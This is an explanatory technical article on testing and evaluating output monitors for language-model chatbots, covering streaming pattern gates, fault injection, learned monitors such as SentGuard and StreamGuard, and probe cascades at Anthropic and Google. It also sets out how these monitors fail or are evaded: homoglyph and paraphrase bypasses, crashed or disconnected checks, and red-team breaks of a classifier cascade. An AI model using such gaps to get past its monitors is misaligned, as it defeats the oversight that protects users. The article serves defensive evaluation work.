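Some deployed systems cut answers off midway. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier on the Claude API can end a reply after some of the text has gone out, and the customer's program then receives a refusal marker. Other trained monitors, such as *SentGuard* (2026), hold back each sentence until they have checked it.

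### Matching patterns across chunks

Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, studied a gate that Frost's own company uses on the output of its product Bee. The gate's policy is an ordered list of rules, each a pair of text patterns. An answer breaks a rule once both patterns have appeared anywhere in the text so far. The gate then withholds the chunk that completed the pair and ends the stream. If one chunk completes two rules, the gate reports the one listed first.

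The simplest correct gate adds each new chunk to the text so far and rescans all of it before deciding whether to release the chunk. This repeats a lot of work, but the obvious shortcuts miss matches. A gate that scans each chunk by itself misses "every two hours" when the phrase spans two chunks. A gate that also scans the 100 characters before the chunk still misses a pattern that requires two words on the same line when those words are 200 characters apart.

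Frost's gate instead runs an automaton for each pattern and keeps each automaton's state between chunks. After "every tw", for example, the state records that the first eight characters of the pattern have matched, so the gate doesn't need to reread them.

Whole words are harder. A pattern for the word "color" should match "color" but not "colors", and when a chunk ends in "color", the next character hasn't arrived. The gate treats the end of the text so far as the end of the word, which makes the match *provisional*. The next character then confirms or cancels it. Frost's example is a rule that is broken when the words "color" and "shape" have both appeared:

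| New chunk | Text so far | "color" | "shape" | Gate's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | Provisional match | No match | Release |
| "s " | colors | No match | No match | Release |
| "color " | colors color | Confirmed match | No match | Release |
| "shape" | colors color shape | Confirmed match | Provisional match | Withhold |

The "s" in the second chunk cancels the first match. If a gate recorded that match permanently, it would later block an answer containing "colors" and "shape", even though that answer breaks no rule. In the third chunk, the space after "color" confirms the match. The fourth chunk completes the pair, and the gate withholds that chunk without waiting for the next letter, which could be another "s".

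### What the theorem guarantees

Frost proves that the automaton gate and the rescanning gate give the same verdict at every chunk boundary up to the first block, so they withhold the same chunk. This holds for any policy in a declared pattern language, any text and any way of splitting the text into chunks. The proof shows by induction over characters that, after each one, the automaton's stored state gives the same answer as a fresh scan of all the text so far.

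The theorem compares two gates on the same split, but a gate's decision can depend on how the text is split upstream, contrary to what Frost writes about the design. If "colors color shapes" arrives as a single chunk, both gates release it, because it doesn't contain the word "shape". If it arrives as in the table, with the final "s" in a fifth chunk, both gates block it at the fourth. An answer that breaks a rule when read whole is blocked under every split, because either gate has read all of it by the last boundary. In the terms used for edit automata, splitting can violate transparency but not soundness.

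A correct block may still come too late to help. In the hospital's example, the gate meets its specification by withholding " hours", but the patient has already read "Take paracetamol every two", which is the dangerous part of the advice. Larger chunks make this less likely, as does holding back any sentence that mentions a dose.

The pattern language allows literal text, sets of characters, alternatives, repetition and word boundaries under ASCII rules, which cover the basic English letters, digits and punctuation. A Cyrillic "о" looks like a Latin "o" but is a different character, so an answer that used it in "hours" would pass. An answer that said "have another dose each time two hours have gone by" would also pass. Frost describes the four-rule production policy as a small backstop and does not claim that it catches harmful text in general. Any addition to the pattern language would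 need a new proof.

### 200,000 cases without a mismatch

The theorem is about an algorithm, and two programs implement it, one in Python and one in TypeScript. Frost ran both against a rescanning gate and compared all three at every chunk boundary. Each test case was one text with one way of splitting it:

| Policy | Hand-picked texts | Cases from hand-picked texts | Cases from generated texts | Total | Mismatches |
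|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 37 | 1,653 | 100,000 | 101,653 | 0 |
| Public substitute | 10 | 345 | 100,000 | 100,345 | 0 |

The substitute lets outsiders repeat the test without seeing the company's private patterns. Each hand-picked text breaks a known rule, and Frost tested it whole and split in two at every position. These texts guard against three programs agreeing only because nothing ever matches. The generated texts include matches, near misses that are one character off, changes of case, line breaks and characters outside ASCII.

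A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each case fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who had seen no complications and might conclude that there would never be any. If there are no failures in 101,653 cases, the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

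That figure is too favourable here. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) states that the rule applies to independent trials. Frost's 100,000 generated cases are 10,000 texts with ten splits each, and a text that causes an error in one of the programs may well do so at several splits. Counting each text once gives a bound of about 3 in 10,000, which is ten times higher. Either bound applies only to texts from the same generator, not to a hospital's real answers, and still less to text that an attacker has designed to cause a mismatch.

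*Differential testing* compares two versions of a program on random inputs, and it finds faults that other checks miss. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes its use on Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. Amazon wrote two versions of the engine that applies these rules, a short model in Lean with proofs and a much longer production program in Rust, and it compares them on millions of random inputs a day. Disagreements between the two versions revealed 10 bugs. *Property-based testing*, which checks that a general rule holds on random inputs, found another 11. One such rule is that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy.

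The test inputs need to be chosen carefully. When the Cedar team generated policies and requests independently, most of the policies referred to things that didn't exist, so the tests mainly exercised the error messages. The team now generates a consistent set of definitions first and builds both policies and requests from it. For the hospital, random strings of letters would be just as uninformative, because almost none would mention a dose.

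Comparing the programs with each other also can't reveal a mistake they share. Frost's three programs all take their patterns from one policy file, so if that file contained the typo "evry two hours", all three would release the dangerous advice and the test would report no mismatch. No outside group has repeated the tests.

### When rescanning is faster

Frost timed the gates on harmless text of up to 16,384 characters, roughly 2,500 words. The table gives the total checking time for the longest text as the median of 25 runs on one computer.

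| Characters per chunk | Automaton gate | Rescanning gate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 ms | 769.5 ms |
| 32 | 31.4 ms | 192.7 ms |
| 64 | 30.2 ms | 96.6 ms |
| 128 | 29.6 ms | 48.4 ms |
| 512 | 29.4 ms | 12.4 ms |

The automaton gate reads each character once, so chunk size hardly affects its speed. The rescanning gate reads about 16.8 million characters with 8-character chunks and about 270,000 with 512-character chunks, which is 62 times fewer, and its measured times differ by the same factor. With 512-character chunks, rescanning is faster because Python's built-in pattern matcher takes much less time per character than Frost's automaton.

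At the measured speed, rescanning a 400-character answer in 8-character chunks would take about half a millisecond. The hospital could reasonably choose the rescanning gate, which is easier to read and verify. The automaton would better suit services with long answers or very many users.

### Testing that the monitor is read-only

Forensic investigators read a suspect's disk through a *write blocker*, a device that should let them read the whole disk without changing it. *A Strategy for Testing Hardware Write Block Devices* (2006), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how to test these devices, and much of the method carries over to monitors. The method relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from every byte of the data, which in practice changes if any byte does. In the procedure given by NIST (2012), the tester fills a disk with known content,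 hashes it, sends every read and write command through the blocker, hashes the disk again, and then inspects the disk to find which writes got through.

The hospital can hash each draft as it leaves the generator and again as it reaches the phone. If the gate cuts a streamed answer short, the two hashes will differ even though nobody edited the text, so the test should compare the released text with the same number of bytes from the start of the draft. *RFC 9530*, Polli and Pardue's web standard for sending hashes with content, warns that a hash sent with the text can catch faulty software along the way, but a hostile program on the route can change the text and replace the hash to match. It also warns that a hash sent at the end of a stream arrives after an eager reader has finished. The hospital should therefore compute both hashes where the monitor can't alter them, and shouldn't rely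 on the comparison to protect a patient who is already reading.

Matching hashes show only that nothing changed in those runs, so a monitor that could edit the text but didn't would also pass. NIST describes a similar problem with write blockers. A blocker may let through a newer write command that an old test disk doesn't understand, and the hashes will still match because the disk ignored the command.

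A stronger test runs the monitor under an account that can't write to the drafts, the gate or the generator's workspace. Engineers then replace the monitor with a test program that attempts every kind of write, using different text for each so that they can identify any that succeed. They have to inspect the draft itself, since NIST notes that a blocker may report success for a command it has blocked. They should also run the test program once with write permission restored. If its writes still fail, the program is broken, and the earlier failures aren't evidence that the restrictions work.

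This test covers only the writes on its list. NIST first proposed that a blocker should stop all write commands, then noticed that the SECURITY ERASE UNIT command also changes the disk. The list also goes out of date. Of the 21 write commands that NIST tabulated, only four appeared in all seven versions of the disk standard. For a monitor, a list limited to file writes would have missed the shell variables that the Codex reviewer could change. Passing the test rules out only the routes that the testers tried, on the version of the software they tested.

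Engineers can test how a gate handles different chunks by sending each test answer whole, then one character at a time, then split in two at every position. Any text the gate releases should exactly match the beginning of the draft. If an answer passes whole but fails at some split, the cause may be a provisional match, and the hospital can decide whether to tolerate it. The test should also run two patients' conversations simultaneously, with half of a forbidden pair in each. Frost requires separate state for every stream, and a gate that mixed the two streams would block an acceptable answer. These tests don't cover patterns that are absent from the test answers.

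### Crashing and delaying the monitor

A gate may go months without running its instructions for a missing verdict, so a mistake in them can go unnoticed until they are needed. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2015) examined 198 user-reported failures in distributed systems. In 92% of the catastrophic ones, the software had mishandled a non-fatal error, and some of the error-handling code was empty or contained only a note to write it later. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, identifies the mistake to look for in gates, which is that the controller carries out the model's raw action because the checking program has crashed.

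Engineers can provoke such errors by putting a small program between the gate and the monitor. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses such interceptors around agents' tools, model calls and guardrail checks. They can delay a reply, raise an error, corrupt the content or reverse a guardrail's verdict. The hospital's gate should withhold the text in the first three cases. When a reply is delayed, the test should also confirm that the gate doesn't apply the late verdict to the next chunk. The gate can't distinguish a reversed verdict from a real one, so this case tests whether anyone notices afterwards that the log records "release" next to a forbidden answer.

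The timing of the crash matters. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, tested a control layer that passes an agent's requests to outside services. They killed the layer's process at three different points, restarted it with a different service as first choice, and counted how often the action happened twice.

| When the process died | Records kept in memory | Records kept on disk |
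|---|---|---|
| Before the action | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| After the action, before the reply | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| After the reply, before passing it on | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The five repeats with records on disk all involved services that don't recognise a repeated request. An engineer who tested only the first kind of crash would have concluded that the system recovers perfectly. A hospital agent with the same fault could send the same prescription request to the pharmacy twice, even though the gate had approved it once and changed nothing.

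A streaming gate can also fail if its monitor restarts between "color " and "shape" with its state erased, because the monitor then has no record of the first word and will release the second. Frost therefore requires the replacement monitor to reread the text already sent. Engineers can test this by killing the monitor between the two halves of every hand-picked violation.

Passing all these tests shows only that a gate handles the crashes the testers staged. Waghmare and Sufi point out that their tests used scripted requests and simulated services, and didn't include power cuts or crashes at arbitrary moments.

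### Planting known violations

A gate can fail even when every program is running, because a verdict never reaches it. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, reproduced such a case in NeMo Guardrails. A pattern detector returned a positive result for the forbidden text, but nobody had connected that result to the decision to block, so the text went out, as it would have with a better detector.

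Liao confirmed 18 such faults in 11 projects by planting a *canary*, a harmless marker that the policy forbids, and running the software before and after its developers fixed the fault. In 14 cases, the fault affected an enforcement step, such as blocking a reply or pausing a tool call. In others, the monitor's input was incomplete, for instance because developers had added a new type of request or stream and the monitor still inspected only the old one.

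Engineers should put the canary, a forbidden test phrase, in only one output channel at a time. If they put it in the chat window, the emailed transcript and the read-aloud feature at once, a block in the chat window could hide the lack of checks on the other two. They should also record detection and blocking separately. In the NeMo case, a test that checked only whether the detector had found the canary would have passed.

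Tests also need an explicit check for blocking. Anthropic warns that a refusal on its API arrives as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. A test with this flaw would record a blocked canary as released.

Liao chose cases from published repairs, so they don't show how common these faults are. Liao confirmed no such faults in a batch of 55 randomly chosen code changes. When a gate blocks a planted violation, this proves only that one route worked for one marker at the time of the test.

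### Breaking the monitor to test the tests

*Mutation testing* checks whether a set of tests would detect a fault. Engineers insert one deliberate fault into the program, run the tests, and expect at least one to fail. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes faults for access rules, such as turning a permission into a prohibition, or adding a rule to see whether the tests check what happens by default. In the hospital's monitor, an engineer might raise a dose limit, or delete the line that withholds an answer when the dose doesn't match the record. In a streaming gate, the most informative fault swaps the steps "decide" and "release". Tests on complete answers will still pass, so the swap shows whether any test records what the patient had already received when the gate made its decision.

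Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, applied the method to a program that checks the evidence behind published claims about AI agents. The program had 112 statements that refuse bad evidence. Hill disabled them one at a time, and in 75 cases every test still passed. The 16 planted forgeries, written to prove that the program could refuse, detected only ten of the disabled statements by themselves. They could have detected at most 16, because each forgery can expose at most one missing refusal.

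Hill then repaired four known holes and added a forgery for each, but the tests still caught only 37 deletions among the original 112 statements. Detection improved when Hill wrote a separate test for each refusal whose deletion had gone uncaught. The tests then caught 112 of 119 deletions, and in a later version all 143 that Hill counted as testable.

Much earlier, one of Hill's measurements gave a perfect score that was meaningless, because two tests were already failing before Hill deleted anything and the scoring program therefore counted every deletion as caught. Engineers therefore have to confirm that all tests pass on the intact program first. Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem in their own system. Their tests caught all five faults they inserted, but a separate check on replacement services accepted an empty list of test cases, because "every case matched" is true when there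 are no cases.

Five hand-chosen faults are a small sample of what can go wrong, and even deleting every rule in turn covers only rules that exist. Hill's method missed one of the four holes because the program had no statement there to delete. If nobody at the hospital wrote a rule for doses given in teaspoons, removing the other rules one by one won't reveal that it is missing.

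## Experiments on how well monitors judge text

Pattern gates such as Frost's miss dangerous advice when its wording isn't on their list, so most monitors for free text are language models trained on examples. Their verdicts come with no proof of correctness, so researchers measure how often they are wrong.

### From text to score to verdict

A learned monitor reads a text and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates the probability that the text breaks the policy. Developers train it on thousands of answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe", adjusting its parameters until its scores come close to the labels. The operator chooses a threshold, and the gate withholds every answer that scores at or above it.

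Suppose the hospital's monitor gives four good answers the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.65, and gives two answers with wrong doses 0.55 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate catches both wrong doses but also withholds one good answer. With a threshold of 0.7, it withholds no good answers but releases one wrong dose. No threshold sorts all six correctly, because one good answer scores higher than one with a wrong dose. Moving the threshold exchanges misses for false alarms, so reducing both requires a better monitor.

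Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The hospital's six answers form eight pairs of one bad and one good answer, and the bad answer scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 0.875.

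A high AUROC can mislead an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor that predicts whether an AI agent will follow instructions planted in its data. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but with a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed such instructions. AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of a harmful and a harmless case, whereas a strict threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores.

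### How much the monitor reads at a time

A monitor can check an answer once at the end, after each sentence or after each token. Checking at the end gives the monitor the most context but keeps the patient waiting. *SentGuard* estimated the delays by replaying recorded answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 sentence-like chunks, with 36 milliseconds for each check. The table assumes a generator that writes 40 tokens a second.

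| Schedule | Checks | Delay added by checking | Reader sees the first text after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 36 ms | About 4 seconds |
| Each chunk, while the generator waits | 16 | 576 ms | About 0.3 seconds |
| Each chunk, while the generator writes the next one | 16 | 36 ms | About 0.3 seconds |

In the last row, a buffer holds each chunk until the monitor clears it, while the generator keeps writing. The checks add almost no delay as long as checking a chunk takes less time than writing one. At 320 tokens a second, this is no longer true, and the added delay rises to about 100 milliseconds.

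Checking every token is practical if the monitor processes only the new token each time. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) timed monitors of this kind at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The fastest took about a quarter of the time a small language model needed to write a token, and the slowest took almost as long as the model. But a token carries little meaning, so after "take two", the monitor can't tell whether the next word will be "tablets" or "packets".

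A *probe* reads the generator's *activations* rather than the text. Activations are the numbers that a language model computes internally for each token. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. This needs little extra computation because the generator has already computed the activations. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

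A probe is still read-only, since it uses activations the generator computes anyway and changes none of them. But it needs access to the generator's internals, so engineers have to show that it can't change them. A probe also works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, and a hospital that rents its chatbot through an API usually can't install one.

### SentGuard checks after every sentence

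A monitor that judges unfinished answers must be trained on unfinished answers, which are awkward to label. If developers labelled every opening of an unsafe answer as unsafe, the monitor would learn to block harmless phrases such as "The usual dose is". For *SentGuard* (June 2026), researchers at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory built StreamSafe, a collection of 62,000 whole and partial conversations with a separate label for each partial answer. They cut answers at sentence ends and took most samples from around the sentence where unsafe content first appears. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model, first on whole answers and later on partial ones too.

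The paper compares SentGuard with seven other models on StreamSafe and four public collections. The table shows averages over the five collections for SentGuard and five of those models. A false alarm is a harmless answer that the monitor flagged at any point.

| Monitor | Designed to read | Unsafe answers found within two sentences | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | Sentences | 90.5% | 7.4% |
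| WildGuard | Whole answers | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Whole answers | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Tokens | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | General-purpose model | 66.3% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | General-purpose model | 53.6% | 9.0% |

SentGuard did better on both measures, so its lead isn't just the result of a different threshold. Most of the lead seems to come from training on partial answers. The same model found 61% of the unsafe answers in the public WildGuardTest collection within two sentences when trained only on whole answers, and 89% when also trained on partial ones.

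SentGuard's lead almost disappears when the monitors judge finished answers. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of unsafe answers found with the share of alarms that are correct. SentGuard averaged 88.7, Qwen3Guard-Gen 88.5 and WildGuard 88.3. SentGuard's average includes a 98.7 on StreamSafe, which the same team built and labelled. Without StreamSafe, its average would be slightly lower than the other two. A hospital that buffers whole answers therefore has little reason to prefer SentGuard.

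The false alarm rate averaged 7.4% but varied widely between collections. It was about 4.5% on WildGuardTest and 15.2% on Safe-RLHF, another public collection, so the hospital can't assume that its own rate would be near the average.

A monitor that flags an unsafe answer within two sentences may still let the first sentence through. SentGuard flagged about 80% of the unsafe answers at their first sentence. For the rest, at least one sentence passed the gate, though it may have been harmless by itself. Within six sentences, SentGuard had flagged about 97%.

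### StreamGuard forecasts the rest of the answer

SentGuard checks the text generated so far for unsafe content. StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues presented in April 2026, estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be.

StreamGuard was trained on partial answers. Four language models completed each one four times, a separate safety model scored the 16 completed answers, and the average score became the training label. Suppose the partial answer is "You can take paracetamol every". If 14 completions continue with a safe interval and score 0, and the other two continue with "two hours" and score 1, the label is 2/16, or 0.125. StreamGuard learns to predict these labels directly, so it doesn't have to generate completions when it monitors an answer.

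The main comparison was between StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream, which was trained to find the first token at which an answer has become unsafe. An alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of the sentence in which the unsafe content began, according to human-readable annotations. On 813 unsafe answers, StreamGuard was on time for 92.6% and missed 4.9%, while Qwen3Guard-Stream was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard therefore caught about 22 more answers on time. On a separate set of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, the two had nearly the same false-alarm rate, 4.5% and 4.6%.

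The timing test provides little evidence about forecasting. In 91% of the answers, the annotated sentence was the first one, so a monitor could be on time without looking ahead. StreamGuard also reads the user's question, and every answer in this test was unsafe, so a monitor that only reacted to alarming questions would have scored well. The false-alarm test is the main evidence that StreamGuard does more than react to alarming questions.

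Kavumba and colleagues also varied the training labels, using only the highest or the lowest of the completions' scores instead of the average.

| Label for a partial answer | On time | Missed | False alarms on harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score among the completions | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

A monitor trained on the highest score learns to flag an answer if any likely ending is harmful. It catches more harmful answers and catches them sooner, but it also stops more answers that would have ended harmlessly.

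### Is it fair to withhold text on a forecast?

Any unfairness in stopping an answer early falls on the person who would have read it. Suppose a father asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler who has been in the medicine cupboard. A helpful answer and a harmful one may begin with the same words. If the monitor gives that opening a score of 0.6 and its forecasts are accurate, four in ten of the answers it stops at that score would have been harmless. The generator never writes the sentence that would have shown they were harmless. The gate therefore gives up, by design, what Ligatti and colleagues called transparency.

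StreamGuard's labels are based on completions from Llama and Qwen models, and a hospital's chatbot might handle the same opening more carefully. People who ask the chatbot about overdoses or drug interactions would lose good answers far more often than people who ask about visiting hours, because their questions more often lead to bad answers from those models.

The argument for acting on a forecast is that nobody can recall released text. That is a good reason to stop showing text, but a weaker reason to discard the answer. A gate with a buffer can use the forecast to decide when to pause the display, let the generator finish out of sight, and then judge the finished text. The father waits a few seconds longer but still gets the answer if it turns out well. The hospital also learns how often its forecasts were wrong, which it couldn't do if the generator stopped at every alarm. Stopping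 generation early saves computing time, but for medical questions that seems less important than these benefits.

### When violations are rare

Test sets for monitors contain a larger share of unsafe answers than real traffic does. Suppose 100 of a million answers break the hospital's policy. At its average rates, *SentGuard* would find about 90 of them within two sentences, but it would also wrongly flag 7.41% of the other 999,900, or about 74,000. Only about one alarm in 820 would be correct, and a nurse reviewing them would soon stop expecting to find a violation.

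In practice, there would probably be fewer false alarms, because test collections include harmless answers chosen to look suspicious. But even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give 1,000 false alarms for 90 correct ones.

A second monitor that checks only the flagged answers can remove most of the false alarms. If it confirms 95% of the real violations it receives, the number of false alarms that remain depends on how often it repeats the first monitor's mistakes.

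| Arrangement | Violations withheld | Good answers withheld | Share of withheld answers that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 90 | 74,093 | 0.1% |
| Second monitor repeats 1% of the false alarms | 86 | 741 | 10% |
| Second monitor repeats 20% of the false alarms | 86 | 14,819 | 0.6% |

The last row shows what might happen if the same tricky answers mislead both monitors. A second monitor of a different kind is therefore more useful than another copy of the first, even a larger one.

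This arrangement is called a *cascade*. The second monitor can't catch violations that the first one missed, but it lets the operator set a lower threshold on the first. An alarm from the first monitor only triggers a second check, so the hospital can tolerate many more alarms and miss fewer violations. The more expensive second monitor still checks only about 7% of the traffic in this example.

### Anthropic's cascade on production traffic

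Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built such a cascade to stop the company's Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the final version, a probe reads Claude's activations throughout every conversation. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the conversation too. The verdict then depends on a weighted sum of both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

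Keeping the probe's score in the final verdict helped because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On recorded attempts to get past the safeguards, the probe's scores agreed with the classifier's less than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier also caught more attempts than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the final system in a *shadow deployment* from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It judged real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without refusing any of it, so they could count what it would have refused. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. The table compares the system with three earlier designs. Red-teamers, whom Anthropic rewarded for finding failures, tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions.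 An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it worked for more than five of the questions.

| Design | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
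| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The reduction in compute is the firmest result. In the cascade of two classifiers, the small one used about 77% of the compute because it read everything, and the probe does the same job with almost none. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier in the second row, but it refuses slightly more often than either of the two designs before it.

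A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, far fewer than SentGuard's 74,000 false alarms, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's policy covers one narrow subject, and its rate was measured on ordinary traffic rather than a difficult test collection. The 500 also include any correct refusals. If 100 requests in a million were real violations, at least 400 of the refusals would still be mistakes.

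The red-team result is weaker than it looks. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that got answers to all eight questions even half as full as an unprotected model's. But they found one serious vulnerability, which is too few to compare the final system with the previous one. If the two were equally vulnerable, 198,000 independent attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. Experts outside the reward programme completely broke the cascade of two classifiers, with much effort and automated tools, after the paid red-teamers had failed to. This illustrates Anderson's point that a failed attempt establishes very little.

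### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only users' prompts, so they aren't output monitors, but the study shows better than Anthropic's how a probe can fail when traffic changes. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones, some with more than 900,000 tokens.

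| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring tokens | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Probe that takes the highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

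The four monitors look fairly similar on short prompts. In a long prompt, a harmful request of 50 tokens barely changes an average over 900,000. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead solves this problem, but with so many tokens, a harmless one is likely to score high. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum avoids both errors. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

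Google's cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a larger Gemini model, whose decision replaces the probe's. Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, cannot clear a conversation on its own, because the probe's score also counts.

One combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. The margins of error overlap for most combinations, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has put probes like these into production, but Kramár and colleagues don't give their refusal rate. They also report that their methods don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

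### Setting a limit on false alarms

An operator may want to set a monitor's false-alarm rate in advance. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this with conformal risk control (CRC), which works with any monitor that produces scores.

Suppose nurses label 100 of the chatbot's answers as acceptable, and the hospital wants to withhold at most 5% of acceptable answers. The monitor scores each answer after every sentence, and an engineer notes the highest risk score that each answer reached. If *k* of the *n* answers would trigger an alarm at some threshold, CRC accepts that threshold only if

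(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.05.

With 100 answers, *k* can be at most 4. The engineer picks the lowest threshold that keeps *k* within this limit, to catch as many bad answers as possible. A simple count would have allowed five alarms, but the stricter rule allows for luck in which answers were chosen. If the next acceptable answer is equally likely to hold any of the 101 ranks, its chance of being in the top five is 5/101, just under 5%.

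The engineer has to use the highest score from each answer because each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check would flag 40% of harmless items over ten independent checks.

CRC's guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 100 answers that the nurses might have labelled, so the hospital's own set could give a rate above 5%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that needs more data, in which the limit holds with a chosen confidence. Gao shows that a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent harmless examples. With fewer, the chance that none of them comes from the highest-scoring 5% is above 5%. By the same formula, a limit of 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's system refused traffic, would require about 6,000 examples.

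*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole history of scores, whereas CRC reacts to a single bad one. After each step, e-valuator estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. This ratio starts at 1, and its average in successful runs never rises above 1. An alarm set at 20 would therefore go off in at most 1 in 20 successful runs, however many steps they have.

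That reasoning requires the exact probabilities, but e-valuator has to estimate them. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore use a second set of successful runs to set the alarm level, which gives a limit that holds with a chosen confidence even if the estimates are poor. In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, a version without this correction exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on one model's solutions to mathematics problems.

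Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six collections of mathematics problems and general questions, where a "failed run" ends in a wrong answer. Schirmer and colleagues added harmful text. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* gives approximate figures from their comparison with the false-alarm limit at 20%:

| Task | Failures found by CRC | Failures found by e-valuator | Share of text read before the alarm, CRC / e-valuator |
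|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics by Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% / 40% |
| Mathematics by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% / 49% |
| Harmful single answers | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% / 14% |
| Harmful long conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% / 55% |

CRC seems faster on long conversations, but each method's delay is averaged over only the failures it found. If CRC finds mainly the conversations that go wrong early, that alone will make it look fast. The gap between the last two rows comes more from the scores than from either method. A model trained to find harm token by token in similar text scored the single answers, while Llama Guard, which had no such training, scored the conversations.

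A limit of 20% would also be far too high for the hospital, which would lose one good answer in five. The methods guarantee a limit on false alarms, but they don't determine how many violations the monitor will miss at that limit.

CRC can limit misses instead if the hospital has labelled violations. A 5% limit requires at least 19. At 100 violations per million answers, the nurses would have to read about 190,000 real answers to find that many. The hospital could write its own examples, but then the guarantee would apply to invented violations.

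### When the traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that future answers resemble the ones used to set the threshold. CRC requires old and new answers to be *exchangeable*, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having the same joint probabilities in any order. A new model, a new group of patients or a winter flu outbreak can break this condition, and the method does not detect when this happens.

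Gao set thresholds for two monitors for agents to keep false alarms to 10%, but the rates on a fresh set of tasks were 18.7% and 20.0%. Chance alone would produce a rate of at least 18.7% in fewer than two of every 1,000 such tests, so the new tasks must have differed from those used to set the thresholds. In another test, Gao had only 23 harmless examples for setting a threshold, too few for even a 10% limit. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, and Gao declined to report this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

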